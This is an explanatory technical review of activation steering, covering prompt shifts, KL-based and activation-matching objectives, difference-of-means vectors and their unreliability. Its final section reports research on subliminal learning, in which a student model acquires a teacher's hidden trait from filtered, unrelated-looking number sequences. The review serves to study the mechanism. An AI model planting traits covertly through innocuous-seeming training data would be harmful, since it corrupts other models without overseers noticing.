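# Training objectives for replacing a prompt with a learned change to a language model's activations

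## How a prompt's effect can be copied by changing activations

Activation steering controls a large language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights fixed. The simplest form adds one list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the activations at a chosen point in the model. This can make the output more flattering, switch it into German, or make it keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Most people get such effects by writing an instruction in the prompt. A change to the activations can also be trained to make the model behave as if a particular instruction were in its prompt when it isn't.

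The *prompted teacher* is the frozen model run with the steering prompt in its context. The *steered model* is the same frozen model run without that prompt but with the learned intervention switched on. Researchers have built steered models without training, by taking the difference between average activations. They have also trained the intervention to reproduce the teacher's activations, to match its next-token probabilities, to predict text written under the prompt, or to prefer one response to another. The objective largely determines whether the steered model copies the prompt or only produces the same visible behaviour.

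Replacing a steering prompt with a vector has practical advantages. A vector takes up no space in the context window, and multiplying it by a number makes its effect weaker or stronger, whereas a prompt's writer can only reword it. A single direction is also much simpler to study than a paragraph's effect on every layer of a network. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that the model performs on itself. Its lay summary adds that prompts work unreliably, that malicious users can hijack them, and that models may forget them in long conversations. Heyman and Vandeputte also acknowledge that their method is not yet a drop-in replacement, because it handles single instructions but not full system prompts.

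In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of controlling two of Google's Gemma models, and prompting beat every steering method they tried. That is a good argument for training steering methods to imitate prompts.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is the *activation* there, and in a model of two billion parameters it holds roughly 2,000 numbers. Layers do not overwrite the activation. Each one adds to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update that layer $\ell$ makes at token $i$ as

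$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The attention term brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The MLP term, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Attention is therefore the only way one token can influence another inside the network, and a token can influence only those that come after it.

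After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into *next-token probabilities* by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The program running the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

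### The prompt shift

Suppose a steering prompt tells the model to flatter the user. This instruction can affect the response only through attention, which at each layer adds information from the instruction's tokens to the residual stream of the response tokens. So the prompt already works by changing the model's activations.

To isolate it, Heyman and Vandeputte take a response that the model generated under the steering prompt and feed the same text through the model twice, once after the steered version of the prompt and once after the plain version. Then they subtract. Write $x$ for the plain prompt, $x'$ for its steered version, $y'$ for the response generated from $x'$, and $A_l(y'_i \mid x)$ for the activation at layer $l$ on the $i$-th response token when the response follows $x$. The *prompt shift* is

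$$\Delta^{\mathrm{acc}}_{l,i} = A_l(y'_i \mid x') - A_l(y'_i \mid x).$$

Adding this shift to the activations from a run without the prompt gives exactly the prompted activations, because the shift is defined as the difference between the two. But computing the shift requires the prompt, so a useful replacement has to estimate it from something else.

Both runs contain the same response, so a difference in its wording cannot explain the difference in activations. But halfway through a flattering reply, the flattery so far pushes the model towards more, even in the plain run. The shift therefore captures only what the prompt adds beyond the effect of the response so far.

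The formula above gives the *accumulated* shift, meaning everything the prompt has done from the first layer up to layer $l$. The *local* shift is the contribution of layer $l$ alone. To compute it, Heyman and Vandeputte take the prompted activations that leave layer $l-1$ and pass them through layer $l$, but with the steering prompt's own tokens swapped for activations from an unsteered run. If $\hat A_l(y'_i)$ is the result, then

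$$\Delta^{\mathrm{loc}}_{l,i} = A_l(y'_i \mid x') - \hat A_l(y'_i).$$

The response tokens enter layer $l$ in their prompted state in both cases, so the difference between them is the effect of giving that one layer access to the instruction. Local shifts do not simply add up to the accumulated shift, because each layer also transforms the shift it receives from the layers below.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt for sycophancy shifts the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, strongly on some tokens and barely at all on others. They saw similar behaviour with other traits and models. The large shifts tend to fall on sentence markers and on points where the reply could still either show the trait or not. Layers that contribute almost nothing locally, except on the first few question tokens, alternate with layers where the prompt is active across much of the text.

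In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering is the last layer with a high local contribution or the one just after it. This pattern could be used to choose a layer, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The steering layers came from Persona Vectors (Chen et al., 2025), except for the 3B model, which that paper had not tested. Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 for that model themselves, so at most six of the nine cases are independent.

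Zhu and Zhu prove, in a limited case, that changing a model's activations can reproduce a prompt's effect. They consider how a single attention head's output changes when one prompt token is appended to the input and the surrounding activations are held fixed. They show that changing the last input token's activation instead can produce exactly the same output from that head, provided that the activation can change in a way that alters how much attention the token receives without altering what it contributes. The result covers one head at one layer, for one later token and for others whose attention queries differ from that token's only in certain directions. Zhu and Zhu do not claim equivalence for a whole model. In their tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally got worse as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions, which suggests that a long prompt may be hard to compress into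 one vector.

### Layer, position and strength

Several design choices are independent of the training objective, and a comparison of objectives is only fair if they stay the same across it.

A vector applied at only one layer has to reproduce the whole shift that the prompt has accumulated up to that layer. It can match the teacher fully only if the prompt contributes nothing further in later layers, and the measured local shifts suggest that it does contribute more. Intervening at every layer is closer to how a prompt operates, because each intervention can supply roughly the local shift at its layer, working on activations that earlier interventions have already changed. However, this requires fitting more parameters, and an error at one layer affects all later layers. Steering a single layer requires finding a good one. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation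 Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of layers on held-out queries and used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, to check quality.

The intervention can change activations on the response tokens only, or on the question tokens too. A steering prompt placed before the question changes both. An instruction placed after the question cannot change the question's activations, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, in the prompt "List some facts about Lionel Messi, ensuring the output is valid JSON", from Stolfo and colleagues, the activations on the first part are the same with or without the JSON clause. Heyman and Vandeputte steer only the response on prompts like this, which have no consistent boundary between instruction and question. For character traits, they tried both settings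 and found no substantial difference.

Other researchers change activations at far fewer tokens. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, intervene on a few prompt tokens and no generated tokens, while Zhu and Zhu sometimes steer only the final prompt token. Both rely on attention to carry the change forward, much as it carries a prompt's influence.

Then there is strength. A *constant intervention* adds the same vector with the same strength at every token it touches:

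$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha z,$$

where $z$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. A *token-dependent intervention* computes the strength at each token from the activation there. Stolfo and colleagues do this with a simple rule. They measure how far activations extend along the steering direction, on average, when the instruction is present, and at each new token they add whatever is missing. If the average is 10 and the current token stands at 7, the rule adds 3. This brings every token to the same level, which is not what a prompt does, given how uneven the shift is. Heyman and Vandeputte instead train a small function to predict the strength from the activation.

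Either way, researchers have to set the overall strength of the change. Wu and colleagues try 14 values for each concept, pick the one that scores best on half of the test instructions, and report its score on the other half. Bao and colleagues object that this search requires sampling hundreds of steered responses for every new vector, and instead train the strength together with the direction.

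### Making the training data

Training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the wanted behaviour, such as a plain question and the same question with an instruction to flatter. The frozen model answers the prompt with the instruction, called the steered prompt, which gives a triplet of plain prompt, steered prompt and response. Running the model on the response after the steered prompt gives the teacher's activations and next-token probabilities at every response token. Running it on the same response after the plain prompt, with the intervention switched on, gives the same quantities for the steered model. A loss can compare the activations or the probabilities from the two runs, or it can use only the probability that the steered model assigns to the response. In every case, training changes only the parameters of the intervention.

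For character traits, Heyman and Vandeputte use the automated pipeline from Persona Vectors. For each trait, it produces 20 training questions, five instructions that call for the trait, and five that call for its opposite. Pairing every question with every instruction gives 100 positive and 100 negative prompt pairs, and sampling ten responses to each pair gives 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative triplets. In their experiments, training on the positive examples alone was enough.

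Prompts sometimes fail, so Heyman and Vandeputte filter the responses using scores from two judge models. One scores the presence of the trait. The other, GPT-4.1 mini, scores *coherence* from 0 to 100, where 50 means a rambling answer that kind of makes sense. They discard any response with a coherence score below 50, any positive example with a trait score below the midpoint, and any negative example with a trait score above it. The coherence judge is told to ignore whether an answer is correct, but also to give the top score only to answers free of hallucinations, which is awkward when hallucination is one of the traits being tested.

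Filtering removes the cases in which the prompted model ignored the instruction or became incoherent, so the student learns to copy the prompt's successes rather than its average behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte do this on purpose, to give the steered model a chance to outperform the prompt it learned from. But scoring higher than the prompted model does not make the steered model a closer copy of it, and anyone who wanted to copy the failures too would have to leave the filter out.

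### The benchmarks

Persona Vectors tests character traits. The steered model answers 20 new questions per trait, ten times each, and the judges score each answer for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned their methods on "apathetic" and "humorous" and report results for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". They compare methods at equal coherence, so that a method can't rank higher just by steering harder and making the text less coherent.

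IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, defined 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit or valid JSON, and used them in 541 prompts. Stolfo and colleagues later prepared a version that pairs queries with and without the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte take 12 types of format instruction and 14 response languages from that version. Five of the 12 types need an argument, such as the number of sections, and a single vector trained for "use sections" cannot specify how many.

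AxBench covers many more behaviours. Each subset consists of 500 concepts for one layer of one Gemma model, and a judge model gives every response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), fluency ($f$) and relevance to the user's instruction ($r$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/r},$$

with $S = 0$ if any mark is 0. Two full marks and a 1 give 1.5; two full marks and a 0 give nothing. Wu and colleagues warn that their concept list, which comes from automatic labels, leans towards concepts tied to particular tokens and misses more abstract ones. They also had GPT-4o mini write the training responses that express each concept. An objective that trains on this text teaches the steered model how GPT-4o mini works a concept into an answer, which need not be how the prompted teacher would do it.

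## Three meanings of a faithful copy

Researchers can compare a steered model with its prompted teacher by their activations, their next-token probabilities, or a score for their finished text. A steered model can do well on one comparison and badly on another, so calling it "faithful" means little unless the writer says which comparison they used.

### Activations

Heyman and Vandeputte measure faithfulness in activations with a *relative root mean squared error* (relative RMSE). They feed the teacher's response through both models and compare how far each has moved, at a given layer, from an unsteered run on the same text:

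$$\text{relative RMSE} = \frac{\lVert \Delta^{\mathrm{prompt}} - \Delta^{\mathrm{steer}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta^{\mathrm{prompt}} \rVert_2}.$$

Here $\Delta^{\mathrm{prompt}}$ is the accumulated prompt shift and $\Delta^{\mathrm{steer}}$ is the total change the intervention has caused up to that layer. A perfect copy scores 0. With the intervention off, $\Delta^{\mathrm{steer}}$ is zero and the score is 1, so a score of 1 means that the steered activations are no closer to the teacher's than unsteered activations are. An intervention can score 1 while changing the activations a lot, if the change is in a poor direction.

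An error of zero is a strict target, because even two prompts that ask for flattery in different words would produce some error. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore also compute the error between equivalent prompts, using the five Persona Vectors instructions for each trait. A steered model with an error below this baseline is closer to its teacher than a model given a paraphrase of the prompt would be. Some trained interventions achieve this, while others have an error above 1 at the layer where they act.

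One weakness of the measure is that it weights errors in all directions of activation space equally, even errors that have no effect on the later layers.

### Next-token distributions

The usual way to compare two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_u P(u)\,\log\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Its value generally depends on the order of the distributions. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's next-token distribution and $p_S$ the steered model's, at the same point in the same response. *Forward KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, weights each token by the teacher's probability, while *reverse KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$, weights it by the steered model's.

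Suppose the teacher opens half its replies with "Brilliant" and half with "Absolutely", and the steered model always opens with "Brilliant". The reverse KL is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the steered model gives no probability to a word that the teacher uses half the time. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. If a student is too limited to match its teacher, forward KL trains it to spread its probability over everything the teacher might say, even if some goes to things the teacher wouldn't say. Reverse KL tends to make it concentrate on one likely option.

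However, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL's mode-seeking tendency fades when the student is far from its teacher, and that forward and reverse KL become equivalent as the teacher's distribution flattens. In theory, reverse KL could then make the student's distribution more spread out than the teacher's, but on average this did not happen in the paper's experiments on large language models.

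### Behaviour

A copy is faithful in behaviour if it matches the teacher's score from a judge model or a script, even where a higher score is possible. These scores are coarse by design. For example, IFEval's script gives full marks to any valid JSON, whether or not the teacher would have written it.

### What one kind of match guarantees about the others

If the steered model matches the teacher's last-layer activation at every response token, its next-token probabilities match too, because the model computes them only from that activation. A near match keeps the probabilities close. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) use forward KL to judge vectors that replace worked examples in a prompt, and they prove that this KL is at most a constant times the root mean squared error in the last-layer activation.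 The unembedding matrix and the step from logits to log-probabilities can each enlarge an error only by a limited factor. Forward KL is an average of differences in log-probability, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Kwon and colleagues state the result for a small set of answer labels, but the same steps work for a whole vocabulary.

The guarantee does not extend to earlier layers, since the prompt goes on changing the teacher's activations in the layers that follow.

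Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report an extreme case in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave a Llama model ten English words paired with shuffled Spanish translations, so the examples no longer taught the task. At one early layer, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from the same prompt with correct translations. They compared this with copying the activations at that layer and every later one, which raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. Copying at the single layer produced none of this gain. In a Qwen model turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, it produced 1.4% of the gain.

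Steering vectors produced 82% of the gain in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but they were 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change in activation. The vectors produced less than 2% of the gain when Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural length. In Qwen, another task's vector, scaled to the same length, worked slightly better than the right one. So at these layers an exact copy of the activation failed to produce the behaviour, while activations very unlike the teacher's produced much of it. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues picked because steering worked well there. They also left the earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers could still use the shuffled examples, which probably explains much of the exact copy's failure.

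Matching a model's outputs does not generally determine its activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this for steering vectors in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, a steering vector $v$ moves the logits by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation at the steered layer. If another vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the outputs. This argument holds for a single prompt, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to satisfy the condition for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not measure $J$. They infer that many such directions exist from the fact that activations vary appreciably along only 57 to 139 directions out of thousands, and they acknowledge that they have not verified the connection.

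The last layer is an exception when the outputs match perfectly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate a theorem that if two models have identical output distributions, and their activations and unembedding vectors span the whole space, then their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. A steered model and its teacher share an unembedding matrix, so this map must be the identity and their last-layer activations must be equal.

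No trained intervention matches exactly, though, and the theorem breaks down for near matches. The same paper constructs pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose activations no linear map can line up. The construction shuffles the unembedding vectors, which steering cannot do, but KL has a weakness that applies to steering as well. It barely registers changes to tokens with almost no probability, even when those changes require large moves in the activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the average squared distance between two models' logits is at most

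$$\frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\tau$ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A bound that loose is no help in practice.

Identical next-token probabilities in every context guarantee identical behaviour, because the two models then produce the same responses equally often. Matching them only on the teacher's responses does not guarantee this, since the steered model writes its own text and may soon reach contexts where the models were not compared. Small errors also add up. The forward KL for a whole response is the expected sum of the values at its tokens, so 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens. A typical response from the teacher is then about 22,000 times less probable under the steered model than under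 the teacher.

By contrast, two models can have the same behaviour score but different probabilities and activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath built two steering vectors for each of five traits, one from a difference of means and one from the direction in which the activations vary most. The two vectors for each trait had cosine similarities between -0.54 and 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. These score differences compare two steered models, not a steered model with an unsteered one, so they would also be small if the steering were weak.

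Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to Qwen's formality vector moved the logits by 40.9, while the original steering had moved them by 43.7. They take this as a sign that the output distributions agree, because swapping in a random vector moved the logits even further. But a change nearly as large as the effect of steering is better read as a sign that the distributions disagree.

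### A worked example with two tokens

A toy model has activations with two coordinates and a vocabulary of "yes" and "no". The log-odds of "yes", $\log\big(p(\text{yes})/p(\text{no})\big)$, equal the first coordinate. The second coordinate has no effect on the output, like a direction in an early layer that no later layer uses.

Without the steering prompt, the activation at each of two tokens is $(0,0)$, so "yes" has probability 0.5. The prompt shifts the activation by $(3,2)$ at the first token and $(1,2)$ at the second, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.953 and 0.731, respectively. The constant intervention adds the same vector $(a,b)$ at both tokens, so it cannot exactly copy the prompt's two different shifts.

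Squared error in the activations is

$$(a-3)^2 + (a-1)^2 + 2(b-2)^2,$$

and the mean shift, $(2,2)$, minimises it.

For forward KL, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradient with respect to each logit as the student's probability minus the teacher's. The steered model gives "yes" the same probability $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ at both tokens, so the gradients cancel when

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{0.953 + 0.731}{2} = 0.842, \qquad a = \log\frac{0.842}{0.158} = 1.67.$$

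For reverse KL with a two-word vocabulary, the same paper's formula reduces to a gradient of $\sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)(a-t)$ at each token, where $t$ is the teacher's log-odds. The factor $\sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)$ is the same at both tokens, so the gradients cancel at $a = 2$, the mean of the teacher's log-odds of 3 and 1. Reverse KL agrees with squared error here only because the first coordinate happens to be the log-odds.

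The two solutions show mode-covering and mode-seeking on a small scale. The teacher's distributions have an average entropy, a measure of spread, of 0.387 nats. The forward KL solution has a higher average entropy, at 0.437 nats, and the reverse KL solution a lower one, at 0.365.

Neither KL depends on $b$, so training leaves $b$ at its starting value, usually 0. A preference objective for "yes" over "no" at both tokens doesn't depend on $b$ either. It also has no best value of $a$, because raising $a$ always makes "yes" more probable, so the objective keeps improving until something else limits $a$. In the table, $a$ is capped at 4, relative RMSE is computed over both tokens together, and KL is averaged across them.

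| Fitted by | Vector | Relative RMSE | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.307 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Squared error | (2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.881 |
| Forward KL | (1.67, 0) | 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.842 |
| Reverse KL | (2, 0) | 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.881 |
| Preference, stopped at 4 | (4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.264 | 0.127 | 0.982 |

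A judge that counted how often the model outputs "yes" would rank the preference vector first, even though that vector brings the activations no closer to the teacher's than no steering does and improves forward KL only slightly. If the model always picked its more probable word, the judge could not distinguish the four steered models, since every positive $a$ gives "yes" both times. Forward KL can also miss errors in the activations. For example, the vector $(1.67, 10)$ has the same forward KL as $(1.67, 0)$ but a relative RMSE of 2.7.

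If the intervention could add a different vector at each token, minimizing squared error or either KL would give first coordinates of 3 and 1 and match the teacher's outputs exactly. With one vector for two different shifts, some error has to remain, and which error remains depends on the loss. Squared error also penalizes mismatches in directions that don't affect the output. This did no harm here, because $b$ could take its best value. In a real model, a simple intervention may have to give up accuracy that matters to reduce those mismatches. Heyman and Vandeputte ran into this on IFEval, where the activation-matching loss barely fell for several types of instruction. Training the same interventions to make the teacher's responses more probable usually worked better there, even though that loss doesn't require the activations to match.

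## Difference of means, the baseline without optimisation

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run the frozen model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that don't, record the activations at one layer, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h,$$

where $P$ holds the activations from the first group and $N$ those from the second. This takes a few hundred runs of the model and no gradients. Trained vectors usually score higher, as Heyman and Vandeputte found, but the difference of means remains a popular choice.

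Methods differ in what goes into the two groups. *Contrastive activation addition* (Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with two possible answers and no steering prompt. The model reads each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the other answer. The researchers record the activation at the answer token, such as "A" or "B", and randomise which letter marks the wanted answer so that the vector doesn't just encode the difference between the letters (procedure as described in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024).

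Persona Vectors (2025) contrasts whole responses instead. Its vector is the model's average activation on responses where it was told to show a trait, minus the average on responses where it was told to do the opposite.

### The least-squares case

There is one case in which a difference of means is exactly the right constant vector to copy a prompt, at least by squared error. Let $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ be the prompt shifts at $n$ response tokens at one layer, and let $\bar\Delta$ be their average. For any vector $v$,

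$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar\Delta - v \rVert^2,$$

because deviations from an average sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $v = \bar\Delta$.

Training a constant vector on the activation-matching loss at that layer alone would therefore end up at the same place. The error that remains comes from the spread of the shifts. As a fraction of the squared error without steering, it is

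$$1 - \frac{\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}.$$

In the two-token example above, this fraction is 1/9, and its square root is the relative RMSE of 0.33 in the table. If all the shifts have the same length and their average cosine similarity with $\bar\Delta$ is $c$, the fraction is $1 - c^2$. At $c = 0.5$, the best constant vector leaves 75% of the squared error.

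The error is zero only if every shift is identical. Heyman and Vandeputte split this condition into two assumptions, that all the shifts lie along one direction and that they all have the same magnitude. They consider a single direction plausible for many behaviours, but their measurements of uneven shifts contradict the assumption of equal magnitude.

### Where practice departs from it

Most published vectors are not average prompt shifts, because the two groups usually contain different text. Suppose $P$ comes from flattering responses $y'$ written under the steered prompt $x'$, and $N$ from ordinary responses $y$ written under the plain prompt $x$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the vector splits into two parts:

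$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y' \mid x') - A(y' \mid x)\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[A(y' \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A(y \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The first part is the average prompt shift. The second is the effect of reading flattering text instead of ordinary text, with no steering prompt in either case. Contrastive activation addition uses no steering prompt, so its whole vector is of this second kind. Such a vector may still steer well, but as a copy of the prompt it counts the effect of flattering text twice, because a steered model also gets that effect from its own reply once the reply has turned flattering.

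If a negative prompt replaces the plain one and the text stays the same, the vector becomes the shift caused by the positive prompt minus the shift caused by the negative prompt. If the two prompts have exactly opposite effects, this vector has the right direction but twice the right length. Otherwise it also includes any effects peculiar to the negative prompt, with their sign reversed.

Some researchers average activation differences at only one token position. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares a neutral prompt with one in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and takes the mean paired difference at the final prompt token. The model has not written anything yet, so differences in the response cannot affect the vector. But the average is the least-squares solution only for that token, and a prompt's effect varies across the response.

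Researchers also usually tune the strength afterwards. In the least-squares case the right strength is 1, and using $\alpha\bar\Delta$ instead adds $(\alpha - 1)^2 \lVert \bar\Delta \rVert^2$ to the average squared error. At a strength of 2, the activations are as far from the teacher's as they would be without steering, and beyond 2 they are further away. A search that maximises a behaviour score may well choose a strength above 2. In the sycophancy experiment, the search covered the layer, strength and sign of the vector, and selected the combination that most improved the correct answer's score relative to the suggested answer's. This makes sense for undoing a prompt's effect, but it fits the vector to a behaviour rather than to the prompted activations.

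Finally, the average does not account for anything after the chosen layer. Later layers respond nonlinearly to a change in activation, so the best vector for the activations may not be the best for the outputs, as in the two-token example.

### The theoretical case for mean differences

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a more general argument for the method. They consider pairs of activations, $h_+$ from a text with the wanted behaviour and $h_-$ from one without it, and look for the vector that minimises

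$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2.$$

By the same algebra as before, the solution is $\mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. The theorem assumes only that both groups have finite means, so it holds even if the behaviour doesn't lie along a single direction or the two groups are hard to tell apart.

The theorem is so general because its claim is limited. It shows that adding the mean difference brings negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners, on average and at one layer, but it doesn't relate that distance to what the model then writes. Im and Li note that the vector may be poor for individual samples. The vector also doesn't depend on how the examples are paired, because shuffling the pairs changes the size of the error but not the positive and negative averages.

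The argument is more useful for explaining why some alternatives fail. Suppose that every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference is then exactly $v^*$. Taking the first principal component of the differences fails because this is the direction in which they vary most, and here they don't vary at all. The first principal component of the activations themselves may be nearly perpendicular to $v^*$, since the largest variation in a set of texts often has nothing to do with the behaviour. A classifier trained to separate the groups may find roughly the right direction, but its weight vector can have the wrong length.

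Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering at layer 13 and choosing the strength on validation data. The mean difference performed best on two-option questions for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept changes to one's goals, it gave the wanted answer an average probability of 86%, against 79% for the classifier vector and 64% for both versions based on principal components.

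The results for open-ended answers were less clear. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and after subtracting the vector. The mean difference had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier vector for the other three. For corrigibility, the ratings differed by 7.6 points with the classifier vector and only 2.3 with the mean difference. For two of the four behaviours where the mean difference had the largest effect, the ratings differed by less than half a point.

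On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer, the mean difference also lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier vector raised it for all seven. Im and Li attribute the drop to the objective, which is only to move negative activations towards positive ones. An average of prompt shifts would take such questions into account if the training data included them, but a constant vector would still push every question equally hard.

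### Effects that vary or reverse

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition much more widely, on 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from -1.5 to 1.5, measured the wanted answer's logit minus the other answer's, and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

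Part of this variation came from the answer format. For example, the corrigibility vector worked better when the wanted answer was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". This happened even though the training data had equal numbers of each.

Tan and colleagues also took vectors extracted under an ordinary prompt and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked in the first setting tended to work in the second, though on average less well, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

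Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in 36 of these datasets, using the Llama model, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. About a third of all samples moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. For each behaviour, they also built a separate vector from each of seven kinds of training prompt, which used different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. All seven kinds worked about equally well on average, but cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. As with Venkatesh and Kurapath's pairs, vectors with similar behaviour scores could point in different directions.

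Two properties of the training activations did predict success. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction with their average. In the most steerable datasets they had high cosine similarities with it, while in the least steerable ones many were scattered or close to perpendicular. The other was how well the vector separated the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun and colleagues projected each activation onto the line through the two group means and computed

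$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the projected groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ their variances. A high $d'$ means that the groups barely overlap. Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

The least-squares formula helps explain the first predictor. When the individual differences disagree in direction, they partly cancel, so their average is short and most of the squared error remains. Braun (2025) found this pattern in a master's thesis on the same datasets and model, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Individual differences were longer relative to their average in the less steerable datasets.

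More data would probably not fix this. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh data, but it still suggests that the average had mostly stabilised. He concludes that a constant vector is too simple for some behaviours. Both predictors can be calculated before steering with very little compute, but the evidence for them comes from one model answering two-option questions, and nobody in these studies tested them on long responses.

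### One vector in place of a system prompt

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, directly tested a difference of means as a replacement for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They wanted to explain *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they told the teacher in a system prompt that it loves cats, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with a recognisable link to cats and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the original model named the cat as its favourite animal 2% of the time, and the students did so 68% of the time, averaged over six training runs.

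Their steering vector is the mean difference between activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral system prompt, taken at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When they removed the trait prompt and generated the numbers by steering with this vector, students still acquired the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations, students acquired almost none of the preference. They found the vector largely necessary and sufficient in this sense in both of their main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b, although subliminal learning was much weaker in Gemma.

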